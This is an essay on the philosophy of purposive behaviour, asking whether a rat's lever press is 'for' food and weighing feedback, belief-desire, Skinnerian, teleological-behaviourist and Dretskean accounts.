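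According to Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, an animal has G as its goal when it is in some condition C in which it always does whatever it thinks will achieve G. For the rat, C might be a brain state that goes with hunger. Since thoughts can be false, a rat pressing a lever that no longer works can meet this definition, and so can a person trying to square the circle.

The definition is hard to apply because we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we assume something about what it believes, and vice versa. An animal that climbs a tree may want food and believe there is some at the top, or it may want warmth and believe there is a fire up there. Bennett pointed out that we can invent such pairs for any single act, and that they predict nothing. He proposed studying many acts together, connecting the animal's beliefs with what it can see, hear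 and smell, and assuming that its wants change slowly unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them. If he is right, a single press is almost no evidence of what the rat is pressing for.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett denied that a thermostat has a goal, although it seems to fit his pattern by doing what will bring the room to 68 degrees. One simple mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains everything it does. Bennett argued that where a goal and a single mechanism cover exactly the same behaviour, we should prefer the mechanism. The same would apply to a chameleon if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained all its catches. But if an animal gets food by running, digging, swimming and keeping still, in response to many different sights and smells, probably no single mechanism covers all of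 that behaviour and nothing else.

A laboratory rat in a bare box with one lever has little chance to vary its behaviour. If every press is the same kind of movement triggered by the same kind of sight, this rule favours the stimulus-response account. Bennett thought it made no difference whether an animal was born with such a link between sight and movement or learned it. He described testing whether an animal that seems to flee leopards is only reacting to a smell, by giving it other evidence of leopards and putting it where its usual movement won't save it. An experimenter could test the rat in the same way, by changing the signs that food is available and the movement that produces it.

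### Steering by error

Two decades before Taylor's book, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer wrote a paper that tried to make purpose scientifically respectable by starting from machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the project got Wiener thinking about purpose.

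Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A clock's movement is orderly but isn't directed at a final condition, and a gun has no goal of its own because someone can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a goal of its own. It works by negative feedback, which means that signals from the target correct the torpedo's course according to its current error. The three men suspected that the brain does something similar. When a patient with a diseased cerebellum lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, much as a machine does when it overcorrects.

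Feedback theorists accept that a thermostat has a goal, but they have been reluctant to say the same of a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl whenever someone disturbs it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, explains that the philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that the parts of a goal-directed system be able to vary independently. A steam engine meets this requirement because its speed and the position of its governor have no fixed relation once someone uncouples them. Tugby also mentions a more permissive response, that the ball has a goal to a very low degree because it can recover from so few disturbances.

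The feedback account doesn't fit a lever press well. The rat may use feedback to guide its paw to the lever, but no signal from the food guides the press while it is happening. In that respect a press resembles a snake's strike, which Rosenblueth and colleagues thought was too fast for the snake to correct, though they still called it purposeful. Over a whole session, something like correction does occur, because the rat presses while it is hungry and slows down as it fills up. But this slowing down makes a full stomach as good a candidate for the goal as the pellet.

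A target that does not exist is a worse problem, because it sends no signals. Richard Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* was an early criticism of the feedback paper, and Tugby finds the problem of missing goals in another piece Taylor published in 1950. Even when the target is real, a failed attempt may not reveal what it was. Tugby's example is his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept. The baby may have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with. Since nobody responded, the crying alone is no more evidence for one of these than for the others.

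Some defenders of the feedback account appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. Israel Scheffler's example was a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. Nobody opens it, but the dog would have gone out if someone had, which suggests that getting out was its goal. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opens and decide to stay, even though it was pawing to get out. We could add "provided that its goal does not change", but then we would be using goals to define a goal. Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave, and the obvious answer is that it wants to.

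Others require the system to contain a representation of its goal. A representation can be of something that does not exist, so this requirement would handle the chemist example. Frederick Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. A natural objection is that a thermostat represents nothing to itself, and that people merely read its dial that way. The idea that a system represents its goal is much more plausible for a person.

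### Wanting and believing

In the most familiar account, an agent acts for a goal when it wants the goal, believes the action will help achieve it, and acts because of that want and belief. Philosophers associate this account with Donald Davidson, who argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reasons people act on are also causes of their actions. Butterfill counts him among the Mentalists.

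This account can explain actions whose goals are never achieved. The pianist can play to please her mother even if her mother left an hour ago, because she still believes her mother is listening in the next room. The causal part of the account matters when an agent has more than one reason to act. The pianist may want to please her mother and also want to finish the recording, and know that playing would do both. Her goal in playing tonight depends on which of these wants causes her to play.

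A want and a belief can also bring about the wanted result by accident. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His want and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go in order to be rid of the weight. The want and belief must therefore cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

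He also denied that creatures without language have beliefs, so a rat could not press for food in his sense. Extending the account to rats requires a weaker state than belief, such as Bennett's registering. Explaining what people do may sometimes require one too. Butterfill asks whether someone running for the last bus thinks he can reach it in time or hopes the driver will see him and wait. The runner may have no view about this, although he is obviously running to catch the bus.

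### The pellet that has not come yet

None of the accounts of goal-directed action requires a later event to cause an earlier one. When a rat presses a lever for the sake of a pellet, what explains the press is already there when the press begins, whether that is the rat's hunger, its information about the lever, or the gap between its present state and some target. If the lever is disconnected, the rat can still press it for the sake of a pellet, but no pellet arrives that could have caused the press. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because it seemed to imply backward causation, and that people had rejected the concept of purpose along with it.

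Wright's formula doesn't require reverse causation, although it looks the most vulnerable to that objection, since it explains an action by what the action tends to produce. A tendency can exist before its effect does, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Tugby points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Nissen argued that the threat of reverse causation remains for nonhuman behaviour, but Wright has to explain how the tendency influences the animal, and he can do that without appealing to the future.

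### Purposes and nerve cells

The physiologist Denis Noble raised a different objection to Taylor's theory in the journal *Analysis* in 1967. As Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, he thought Taylor's defence of teleology required that behaviour could differ at the level of goals without any corresponding difference in the nervous system. He found this hard to accept. If one rat presses a lever for food and another does so only because the lever is in sight, something in their brains must differ.

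Taylor replied that there need not be any gap. Suppose that each piece of behaviour has its own neural state. The neural states might still show no order that would explain what the animal does, even though the behaviour falls into an obvious pattern. A rat that presses a lever, pulls a chain and digs in the corner is looking for food each time. Its neural states on those occasions might have nothing in common that distinguishes them from its neural states when it is doing something else.

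Bennett gives the example of a physiologist who predicts an animal's movements as a predator approaches. If her predictions are perfect, she knows the animal will climb a tree. If they are only nearly perfect, she knows it will make roughly the movements of climbing, but not whether it will get a proper grip, and so not whether it will escape. Someone who knows only what the animal wants and thinks may not be able to predict whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something to improve its chances.

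Noble countered that Taylor's reply turned the validity of teleological explanation into a conceptual issue instead of an empirical one, and he still thinks so. This seems only half right. We have to decide what sort of pattern counts as an explanation, because no experiment will. But we can find out empirically whether a given rat's behaviour follows the pattern, and whether some simple mechanism accounts for the same behaviour equally well.

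### The argument from history to purpose

Most of these accounts make a purposive action depend on how things stand with the agent when it acts. That suggests an argument about reinforcement history:

1. An action explained by its end would lapse if the agent stopped wanting the end, or if the action stopped seeming to lead there.
2. A record of past reward does not itself establish whether that is so now.
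3. Agents with the same history of reward for an action can therefore differ in what they do it for.

Conclusion: the history alone does not determine what the action is for.

Premise 1 should be read as a claim about what would happen if nothing else changed and no other end took over. Otherwise, there are counterexamples. If the pianist is playing both to finish a recording and to please her mother, she may carry on after losing interest in the recording. The dog in the cave might change its mind for reasons unrelated to why it was pawing. Read this way, the premise follows fairly directly from Taylor's, Bennett's and Davidson's accounts, and psychologists rely on something like it when they test whether an action is goal-directed or a habit. It does not follow from Wright's formula as Millikan reads it. If a press is for food because past presses brought food, it could still be for food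 after the rat has stopped wanting any.

Premise 2 allows a record of reward to be good evidence of an agent's goal. If a rat has earned a hundred pellets by pressing a lever and has not eaten since yesterday, it is probably pressing for food. But this inference relies on the rat's present hunger, which is not in the record of rewarded presses. It also assumes that pressing has not become a mere response to the lever, and a hundred rewarded presses do not show whether it has.

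Two hypothetical rats with identical records at the lever show how premise 3 could be true. Overnight, away from the lever, one rat eats some of the same kind of pellets the lever delivers, becomes ill, and will no longer touch them. In the morning both rats press the lever. The healthy rat may be pressing for a pellet, but the other presumably is not. Noble's principle holds here because the rats' brains must differ, and the illness explains why.

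An opponent can fairly reply that the illness is part of the second rat's history too, since it punished eating the pellets. The argument is strongest when the history covers only rewards for the action in question. As we include more of the animal's past, it becomes harder to find two agents with the same history and different purposes. Someone who accepts premise 1 can answer that a fuller history helps only because it lets us work out what the rat now wants and expects. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role than this in explaining present action. Skinner would have objected to premise 2, because he thought that a statement about what an action is for is a statement about its past consequences.

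## Skinner's claim that purpose is a history of consequences

Skinner's view threatens premise 1 as well as premise 2. According to premise 1, a rat that presses a lever for food would stop, other things being equal, if it no longer wanted food. But if "the rat is pressing for food" only means that food has followed such presses in the past, then the statement is still true of a rat that no longer wants food and presses anyway, because food did follow its earlier presses.

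In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) listed twenty common beliefs about behaviourism that he considered wrong, including the belief that it has no place for intention or purpose. In the book's chapter on operant behaviour, he granted that one cannot answer this charge with a stimulus-response formula, but he called operant behaviour "the very field of purpose and intention". He blamed grammar for some of the confusion. People once used "purpose" as a verb, much as we use "propose", but he thought that when we speak of our purpose in going somewhere, we easily suppose that the noun refers to a thing.

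### Posting a letter

In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner imagined watching a man walk down the street. If we add that his purpose is to post a letter, we seem to report something more about the walk, since he might walk the same way for many purposes. Skinner agreed that this adds something, but he held that it names one of the conditions that may be controlling the walk, not a property of the walk itself. He proposed saying that a man acts because of the consequences that have followed similar behaviour before, rather than because of consequences that are going to follow.

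In Skinner's view, a man who says he is going to post a letter knows his own purpose in much the same way as an observer would. He has had more practice at observing himself, so his statement is a plausible prediction from experience. He can still be wrong about his purpose. He may be carrying a letter and post it at the end of the street, yet be walking mainly because he has met someone who matters to him on earlier walks.

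This example suggests that Skinner could identify the purpose, among many past consequences, as the one that keeps the behaviour going. We can look for it by changing one consequence at a time. If the friend starts taking a different route and the man walks less and less, even as letters pile up in his hall, he was walking to meet her. Skinner would call this decline extinction, and he would expect it to take several walks without meeting her.

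But suppose a neighbour tells the man at breakfast that she moved abroad yesterday. If he had been going out to meet her, we would expect him to stay at home that morning. None of his walks has failed yet, so their consequences cannot explain why he stays in. Skinner could reasonably appeal to another part of the man's history, in which acting on what neighbours said usually turned out well. But that reply makes the walk depend on whether it now seems to lead to her, which is exactly the dependence premise 1 describes.

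### Looking for what is not there

Skinner also discussed searching, where the thing the agent seems to be after is absent. He trained a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of a box, then removed the spot. The bird kept returning to the place, raised its head, cocked its eye and sometimes gave a weak peck. We might describe it as looking for the spot. Skinner explained that the sight of the spot had usually come before food, so it had become a reinforcer itself and strengthened the movements that brought the spot into view. On his account, looking for something means doing what has produced it in the past.

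Skinner's account handles missing targets better than the feedback theory does, because it explains the bird's search by a spot the bird has already seen. It does not help with the chemist who spends years looking for an element that never existed. Skinner would have to explain that search by other searches that succeeded, and then say why those successes make it a search for the nonexistent element rather than for one that chemists had already found.

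Skinner applied the same treatment to a man who is opening drawers and lifting magazines, and who explains that he is looking for his glasses. According to Skinner, this means that the man has lost them, that he will stop when he finds them, or that he has found them this way before. These three statements are not equivalent, and only the last is about past consequences. The statement about stopping describes how the man is disposed to behave from now on. It could be true of someone who had never lost anything before, and it is much closer to premise 1 than to a reinforcement history.

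### Thirst as the middle link

Skinner's argument against explaining the search by the man's wish for his glasses is also in *Science and Human Behavior*, where he used the example of drinking a glass of water. He described a chain of three links, in which a man goes without water, becomes thirsty, and drinks. If "thirsty" just means "likely to drink", then thirst doesn't explain why he drinks. If thirst is a real inner state, we need some way of knowing about it. If we infer it from the drinking, we can't use it to explain the drinking, and if we infer it from the hours without water, we could have predicted the drinking from those hours. We also usually can't make anyone thirsty except by doing something from outside, such as withholding water or feeding him salt. Skinner thought that a science relating behaviour to outside conditions could do without inner states, though he did not deny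 that they exist.

Skinner also thought that mentalistic explanations did harm, complaining in *About Behaviorism* that they "allay curiosity and bring inquiry to a stop". When a professor goes to the wrong classroom, for example, people say that he is absent-minded and feel that the matter is settled, though they have learned nothing about why he did it. In a 1971 essay on Skinner, Noam Chomsky quotes a bolder claim from *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, that consequences are "taking over the explanatory functions" that people used to give to purposes and intentions.

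The warning about empty explanations is a good one. If we know only that the rat presses the lever, we add nothing by saying its purpose is to get food. But on Taylor's and Bennett's accounts, a rat with this purpose would also pull a chain instead if it found out that only the chain delivers pellets, which an experimenter can test.

The argument from the chain is weaker, because it shows at most that someone who knew enough about a man's past could predict his drinking without mentioning thirst. Skinner listed several ways to make people drink: withholding water, making them sweat, salting their food, and causing blood loss. These outside events have very little in common, but he reported physiologists' explanation that they all raise the concentration of solutions in the body. A man who has just run ten miles and a man who has just eaten a bag of salted nuts have different histories but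 may be drinking for the same purpose, and the obvious thing they share is thirst.

Skinner conceded that independent information about the middle link would be better than information about the history, because it would concern the present, but he thought such information was seldom available. His objection was largely to the evidence available in 1953, and a good test of what an animal currently wants would overcome it.

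### The comparison with natural selection

Skinner later based the case for his view on Darwin, arguing in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that reward shapes an individual's behaviour much as survival shapes a species. In a population of animals, variations that help animals reproduce become more common. Similarly, a rat in a box sniffs, rears, scratches and bumps the lever, and because food follows only the bumps, bumping becomes more common. Skinner described cultural practices in similar terms, as things people do because groups that did them survived. He called operant conditioning "selection in progress" because an observer can watch it happen from moment to moment.

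Natural selection lets biologists explain useful organs without supposing that anyone planned them. Skinner's example was that members of a species have eyes because some of their ancestors could see better and were more likely to pass on the variation. Similarly, he thought a spider can build a web because the webs of earlier spiders caught food. He then wrote that the consequences of operant behaviour "are not what the behavior is now for" and only resemble the consequences that shaped it.

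Skinner's claim that behaviour is not for its consequences is hard to reconcile with his earlier books, which treat statements about purpose as shorthand for statements about history. Many statements about purpose are true if read that way, but they seem to be false if behaviour is not for its consequences. Skinner probably meant only that a future pellet does not cause the rat to press the lever. Nearly everyone accepts that, including philosophers who think the rat's present desire for a pellet does cause the press.

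A more serious difficulty is that biological functions do not lapse the way purposes do. If a well-fed spider spins a web in a clean jar that no fly can enter, the web is still for catching flies, in the sense of "for" that natural selection supports. But if the man takes his usual walk down the street knowing that his friend has gone abroad, he is not walking to meet her, however many times he has met her there. Premise 1 seems to be true of purposes but is false of functions. The comparison with evolution can explain how behaviour comes to look well designed, but Skinner needed a separate argument that a purpose is a kind of function.

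He also denied that animals keep copies of their past rewards and consult them. In Skinner's view, the rewards have changed the animal, and this change is why it now behaves differently. This is plausible, but it creates a problem for him with the imaginary duplicate of the trained rat, which has no history. He would have to predict that the duplicate will press just as the trained rat does, and that its pressing will decline in the same way if the food stops. The duplicate's lack of a history therefore makes no difference to what it will do next, and Skinner would have to explain why it should make a difference to what the duplicate is trying to do.

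### Violins and sticky notes

Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, extends Skinner's argument to human inventions. Darwin thought natural selection could explain the hinge of a mussel's shell, but he seemed to accept that a door hinge needs a human designer. Wasserman doubts that even the door hinge needed a designer who foresaw it.

One of Wasserman's examples is the violin. Nia and colleagues measured the sound holes of 470 instruments and found that the holes had changed gradually, from the round openings of medieval fiddles to the long f-shaped slits of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Longer holes made the instruments more powerful. The rate of change was consistent with small accidents in copying, followed by a preference for the louder results. Wasserman adds that the Law of Effect could have helped, because buyers rewarded the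 makers of better violins. Another example is the Post-it note. Spencer Silver, who worked for 3M, accidentally made a glue that hardly stuck. Art Fry eventually thought of putting it on small squares of paper. The process took twelve years, and according to Wasserman neither man knew where it would end.

These histories are good evidence that nobody in the tenth century was aiming at the modern violin, but they don't show that violin makers had no aims. A maker could copy his master's pattern to sell an instrument by the spring, and choose the louder of two to please a customer. Wasserman quotes Darwin making the same point about dogs. A man who keeps pointers "naturally tries to get as good dogs as he can" and breeds from the best of them. He has no wish to alter the breed, but over centuries it changes. Wasserman concludes that selection by consequences may be enough to explain creativity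 without design or intention. His examples support this much better for the final product than for the individual acts that led to it.

### Rachlin's longer view

Another behaviourist, Howard Rachlin, agreed with Skinner that purposes are not hidden inside the agent, but he did not identify them with past consequences. In his "teleological behaviorism", a purpose is a pattern in what someone does over weeks or years, and a single act has a purpose because it fits into such a pattern. Rachlin published short stories in 2013 to explain the idea, which the Behaviorist Book Club's *Practitioner Development* summarises as the claim that purpose can be found in outward behaviour over time. One of Rachlin's examples was a man swinging a hammer, who is also driving in a nail, building a house and supporting his family. Each description covers a longer period than the one before, and the longer activity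 explains why he is doing the shorter one.

For the pianist, the pattern might include setting up the microphone on Tuesday, deleting the bad takes, playing the slow movement again tonight and sending the file on Friday. Her parents' praise is part of how she became a pianist but not part of this pattern. Rachlin can therefore separate the origin of her playing from its purpose without appealing to anything in her head. He can also keep much of premise 1, since stopping once she has a clean take would be part of the pattern too.

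Rachlin's account has a problem because some of the pattern lies in the future. If the pianist dies at midnight, she never sends the file, yet she was surely making a recording at eleven. Or suppose she was playing only to relax, and the next day a producer persuades her to release what the microphone happened to pick up. Her playing now fits the pattern of making a record, although that was not why she played. Rachlin could look at even longer stretches of her life, and these would often give the right answer, but they seem to do so by providing better evidence about something that was already true at eleven.

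Experiments may not settle this. Baum, who like Rachlin favours describing behaviour as extended activities, argues that no experiment can decide between this approach and one that analyses behaviour into separate responses and stimuli, because the two differ about what behaviour consists of. He argues that the choice depends on plausibility and elegance. If so, the difficulty of stating the purpose of an interrupted action on Rachlin's view counts against that view.

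### Two readings of one formula

Some philosophers, relying on Larry Wright's formula, thought Skinner was closer to the ordinary idea of purpose than his critics allowed. By this formula, a rat presses a lever for the sake of food if it presses because pressing tends to bring food. "Tends to bring food" could refer to what pressing does now, in this box, or to what presses of the same kind did before. If the rat is trained and the lever works, both readings give the same answer.

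The two readings of Skinner's formula give different answers if someone cuts the wire overnight, so that pressing the lever no longer delivers food. If the formula refers to the lever as it is now, the rat's first press in the morning is not for food. If it refers to past presses, the rat is pressing for food just as it was yesterday, which seems the better answer. But suppose a person who has never seen such a box reads the instructions on the lid and presses the lever to get a pellet. There are no past presses to refer to, so the reading about the present gives the better answer. Neither reading fits both cases, although we would ordinarily say without hesitation that the person was pressing for a pellet, and many people would say the same of the rat.

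Skinner's pigeon experiment raises a further problem. He gave hungry birds a little food every fifteen seconds, whatever they were doing. When food happened to follow a movement, the bird repeated the movement, which made food more likely to follow it again. Some birds hopped from one foot to the other, and others bowed or turned sharply to one side. Food had repeatedly followed the hopping, but the hopping had never produced any. By Skinner's wording, the bird hops because of the consequences that have followed hopping, so it presumably hops for food. By Wright's, it does not, because hopping does not tend to bring food on either reading. The bird may be trying to get food by a method that doesn't work, or it may be hopping out of habit, and its record of rewards fits both descriptions.

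### Is operant behaviour goal-directed?

Jon Ringen, a philosopher at Indiana University, began a long dispute when he argued in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976) that Taylor's analysis of goals gives limited support to Skinner's claim about the field of purpose. He also rejected Taylor's charge that behaviourist research programmes are all mechanistic. A comparison with Pavlov's dog shows why someone might agree with him. The dog's salivating does nothing to bring the food, whereas a rat presses a lever more often because pressing brings food. If an experimenter disconnects the lever and connects a chain, the rat will press less, and it will pull the chain more often once pulling has brought food. Over a few sessions, its behaviour roughly follows what the situation requires for getting food, which is how Taylor defined acting for a goal.

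It follows with a delay, though, and only after the rat has happened to pull the chain. Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, replied that explanations by operant conditioning are not teleological and that Taylor's criticism of stimulus-response theories also applies to Skinner. Porpora also argued that the principle of operant conditioning tacitly assumes a capacity for goal-directed behaviour, and that we no longer need the principle once we admit this capacity.

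A rat's lever press with the left paw and its press with the nose belong to the same operant. If a pellet for one makes the other more likely, the rat must be sensitive to what the two movements achieve, and that looks like the beginning of having a goal. Skinner's answer in *Science and Human Behavior* was that reward strengthens the elements of a response wherever they occur, so movements that share elements gain strength together. Both kinds of press include approaching and facing the lever, for instance. This may explain most of what a rat does in a small box, but it works less well where two movements share only their result.

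Even so, Porpora's conclusion goes too far, because an agent with a goal still has to learn how to achieve it. A rat that wants food and can vary its movements to get it has to learn that a particular lever delivers pellets, and reward for earlier presses is one way it can learn this.

Nissen then attacked the formula both sides had used. Wright thought that intentional human actions occur because of what they tend to bring about, and that we describe animals in the same terms by extension. Nissen denied that this is true even of human actions. The person who reads the instructions on the lid would press the lever just as readily if the instructions were wrong. Her belief about the lever leads her to press it, and the lever's actual tendency to deliver pellets matters only if it influenced that belief. If the formula doesn't fit human actions, we can't explain rats' purposes by extending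 it from humans to rats.

Ringen (1985), in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, answered Porpora by defending the ambiguity in Wright's formula that Porpora had criticised. Because the formula has more than one reading, it can accommodate counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis and allows some operant behaviour to be goal-directed. But Ringen noticed that common-sense judgements about these cases suggest a close connection between having a goal and having beliefs and desires, and he admitted that this could be used against his own earlier position. In the cut-wire case, for example, the obvious reason for saying that the rat is still pressing for food is that it still thinks the lever works. Past rewards explain why the rat thinks so, but misleading instructions could give a person the same belief.

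By 1993, Ringen had changed his classification. In *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences*, he argued that reinforcement and natural selection are both selection processes, which are neither mechanistic nor teleological, whereas mental processes are teleological. This does not contradict his earlier claim that some operant behaviour is goal-directed, because a process without goals can produce something that has them. Natural selection, for example, has no goals but produced people who make plans. Reinforcement could likewise give a rat a goal. Showing that reinforcement is not teleological therefore helps explain how the rat came to press the lever, but does not settle whether it presses for a purpose.

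### A matter of degree

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, rejected Ringen's sharp distinction between selection and truly teleological systems. Ringen had described a truly teleological system as one whose goals let us predict how it will respond to new circumstances. Selection doesn't meet this standard, since it can only preserve a good response that happens to turn up. Dennett agreed about selection but thought that nothing else meets the standard either. He pointed out that engineers range from dull ones, who stick to whatever solution occurs to them, to brilliant ones, but none is guaranteed to find the right design. He compared the perfect teleological system to a frictionless bearing, a useful ideal that no real object matches.

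In Dennett's view, biologists who explain an organ by what it is good for and psychologists who explain an action by its goal give the same sort of explanation. He thought the two seem different because their time scales differ hugely and because critics play down how much both depend on idealised assumptions. The point about idealisation fits what we know about people, who often miss the obvious means to their ends. But a difference of degree can still be large and worth measuring. A rat that needs several unrewarded lever presses before it slows down is less responsive to what leads to food than a person who stops on hearing that the lever is broken. If Dennett is right, we should ask how far an agent can act appropriately before anything has rewarded it for doing so.

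### Handing over a wallet

Dennett had raised that question against Skinner in "Skinner Skinned", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). In his example, a robber holds him up and demands his wallet. He hands it over at once, although he has never been robbed before and so has never been rewarded for giving his wallet to an armed man. He may rarely have been threatened at all, and apologising may have been what worked when he was, but he does not apologise to the robber. Dennett's explanation is that he wants to stay alive and believes that doing what the robber asks will keep him alive.

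A behaviourist would reply that the action is less new than it looks. The man has handed things over thousands of times, to parents, teachers and ticket inspectors, and trouble has often followed when he refused. He also has a long history of responding to what people say. In *Selection by Consequences*, Skinner emphasised that people who heed warnings and follow instructions benefit from what others have already learned. Most adults have heard that you should give a mugger your wallet, and following such advice has usually worked out well for them. This reply is stronger than Dennett's example might suggest, because adults rarely do anything really unprecedented.

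Skinner explains purpose by the consequences that followed similar behavior in the past, so his account depends on what counts as "similar". In his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky joked that, taken literally, the account implies that nobody will respond properly to "Your money or your life" without a past history of being killed. More seriously, he argued that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. If someone looks at a red chair and says "red", a follower of Skinner can attribute the word to the chair's redness. If he says "chair", the follower can attribute it to whatever makes the object a chair. The explanation can never turn out to be wrong, because the follower picks the property after hearing the word and can always find one that fits.

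The same is true of similarity between situations. When Guttman and his colleagues tested pigeons on new colours, they could measure how far each colour was from the original before they counted any pecks. Nobody has a scale like that for comparing a robbery with other situations. Being held up resembles being asked for a ticket, when the man has done well by handing something over, but it also resembles being chased by a dog, when he has done well by running, and being scolded by a teacher, when he has done well by saying sorry. We learn which resemblance to cite only after we see how he responds to the robber.

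Kenneth MacCorquodale, who answered Chomsky in 1970, treated Skinner's account of speech as a hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also apply to speech, and held that Chomsky had not refuted it. One could defend the reply about robberies the same way, since nobody has a full record of the man's life. Skinner accepted a limit on what such a record could explain. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020), he wrote that operant behaviour prepares an organism only for a future "similar to the selecting past". But without an independent measure of similarity, we can't tell where that limit lies.

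Explaining the action by beliefs and desires also leaves room for invention. Someone could claim that the man gave up his wallet because he had always hated it. Bennett's remedy of looking at many actions together helps here. If the man has left his wallet at home, he will probably offer his watch. If the robber wants the car, he will hold out the keys. If he notices that the gun is a water pistol, his hand may stop halfway to his pocket. He may never have been in any of these situations, but we can predict what he will do in each from the same desire and what he would believe at the time. A behaviourist could try to predict the same things from his history, but would have to group situations by what the man takes to be dangerous and what he thinks will get him out of danger. The water pistol case also directly tests premise 1, because he stops as soon as handing over the wallet no longer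 seems necessary to save his life.

His history still matters a great deal. Dennett accepted that experience had taught him what to do when threatened, and without it he might not even know what a gun is. But he can apply what he has learned to situations he has never met, and we can say what he is trying to do without knowing which experiences taught him. A rat's learning may be much narrower. Skinner used one lever and one kind of food, and his pen recorded only presses, so a rat that was trying to get a pellet and a rat that pressed whenever it saw the lever could have produced the same line.

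## Whether learning explains why an agent acts now

Skinner thought that rewards change an animal and that the change is why it now behaves differently, but he had little interest in what the change consisted of. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that learning gives an animal something like beliefs, and that the way the animal learned explains why those beliefs now move it to act. This challenges premise 2, that a record of past reward does not establish what an agent now wants and expects. If Dretske is right, the record helps determine the rat's present reasons.

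Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe the problem Dretske wanted to solve. A man walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks he can get one there. He also walks there because nerve signals make his muscles contract. With a complete biology of his body, we could seemingly explain every step without mentioning the drink. Dretske wanted to show that the man's belief and desire still explain something.

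### Triggers and wiring

If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw onto a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. Dretske therefore defined behaviour as a process in which a state inside the animal, C, causes a movement, M. To explain a lever press, we have to explain why C causes M, not just why the paw went down.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates two kinds of cause with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets the process off. But it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does so because somebody connected it to the heater, and this earlier event is the structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, applies the same terms to a computer.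 Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. He may have wired it that way to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke, and we couldn't tell which by studying the circuit. Suppose he did it for the dog, and the dog has since died. The door still opens on warm days. His wish to let the dog out explains why the thermostat is connected to the door, but nobody now wants the door open for that reason. A structuring cause can be long past, and it affects what happens today only through the arrangement it produced.

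### A bird and some red pellets

Dretske thought learning could set up an animal's behaviour much as an electrician wires a thermostat. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the idea with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets.

Before the bird learns anything, its visual system goes into a certain state, C, when a red pellet is in view. Dretske would say that C *indicates* red pellets, meaning the two reliably go together. Indication is common and doesn't require a mind. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry place the ring may also indicate heavy rain that year. Before the learning, C has no particular connection with pecking.

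The bird then explores and pecks at various things. When it pecks at a red pellet, it gets something good to eat, and this reward builds a connection from C to pecking. The connection forms partly because C indicates pellets. If C had occurred only when the bird was looking at gravel, pecking in that state would have brought no reward, and no connection would have formed.

Dretske held that learning made C a cause of pecking because C indicated red pellets, and that C thereby acquired the function of indicating them. A state with such a function represents what it is supposed to indicate, so C amounts to a belief, or a primitive version of one, that there is a red pellet in front of the bird. The next time a pellet comes into view, it triggers C, and C causes a peck. C causes pecking rather than preening because of what it indicated during training, so Dretske concluded that the bird pecks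 because of what it believes.

The function also allows the animal to be wrong. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the example of his cat Zoey, who learned as a kitten to run to her dish at the sound of somebody pouring food into it. If the sound of marbles triggers the same inner state, she has made a mistake, because the state's function is to indicate food. Without that function, the state would occur with both sounds and neither case would be a mistake.

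The rat's case is similar if pressing the lever brings food only while a light is on. Many states of the rat's brain vary with its surroundings, but only the one that indicates the light comes to control pressing, because only the light is correlated with the reward. Lockery and Stich thought this fitted the neuroscience of the time. Researchers had found brain states that vary with particular stimuli, and regions where artificial stimulation produces particular movements. They knew much less about how operant conditioning connects the two.

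Thorndike would have recognised most of this account, in which a reward builds a connection between a situation and a response. Dretske adds a claim about why the connection formed, and on that basis he calls it a belief, whereas Thorndike considered it a mere bond. But the bird's nervous system would be the same on either description, so anyone who doubts that Thorndike's cats had reasons for clawing the loop may also doubt that the bird has a reason for pecking.

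### Where the desire comes in

A belief about pellets does not move a bird to act unless the bird wants pellets. Ludwig reports that Dretske defined a "pure desire" for a result, R, as a tendency to learn. An animal has a pure desire for R if, when a movement brings about R in the presence of some indicator, the animal tends to form a link from that indicator to the movement. A hungry rat has a pure desire for food because getting food leads it to form such links. On this definition, wanting food makes food a reinforcer for the rat.

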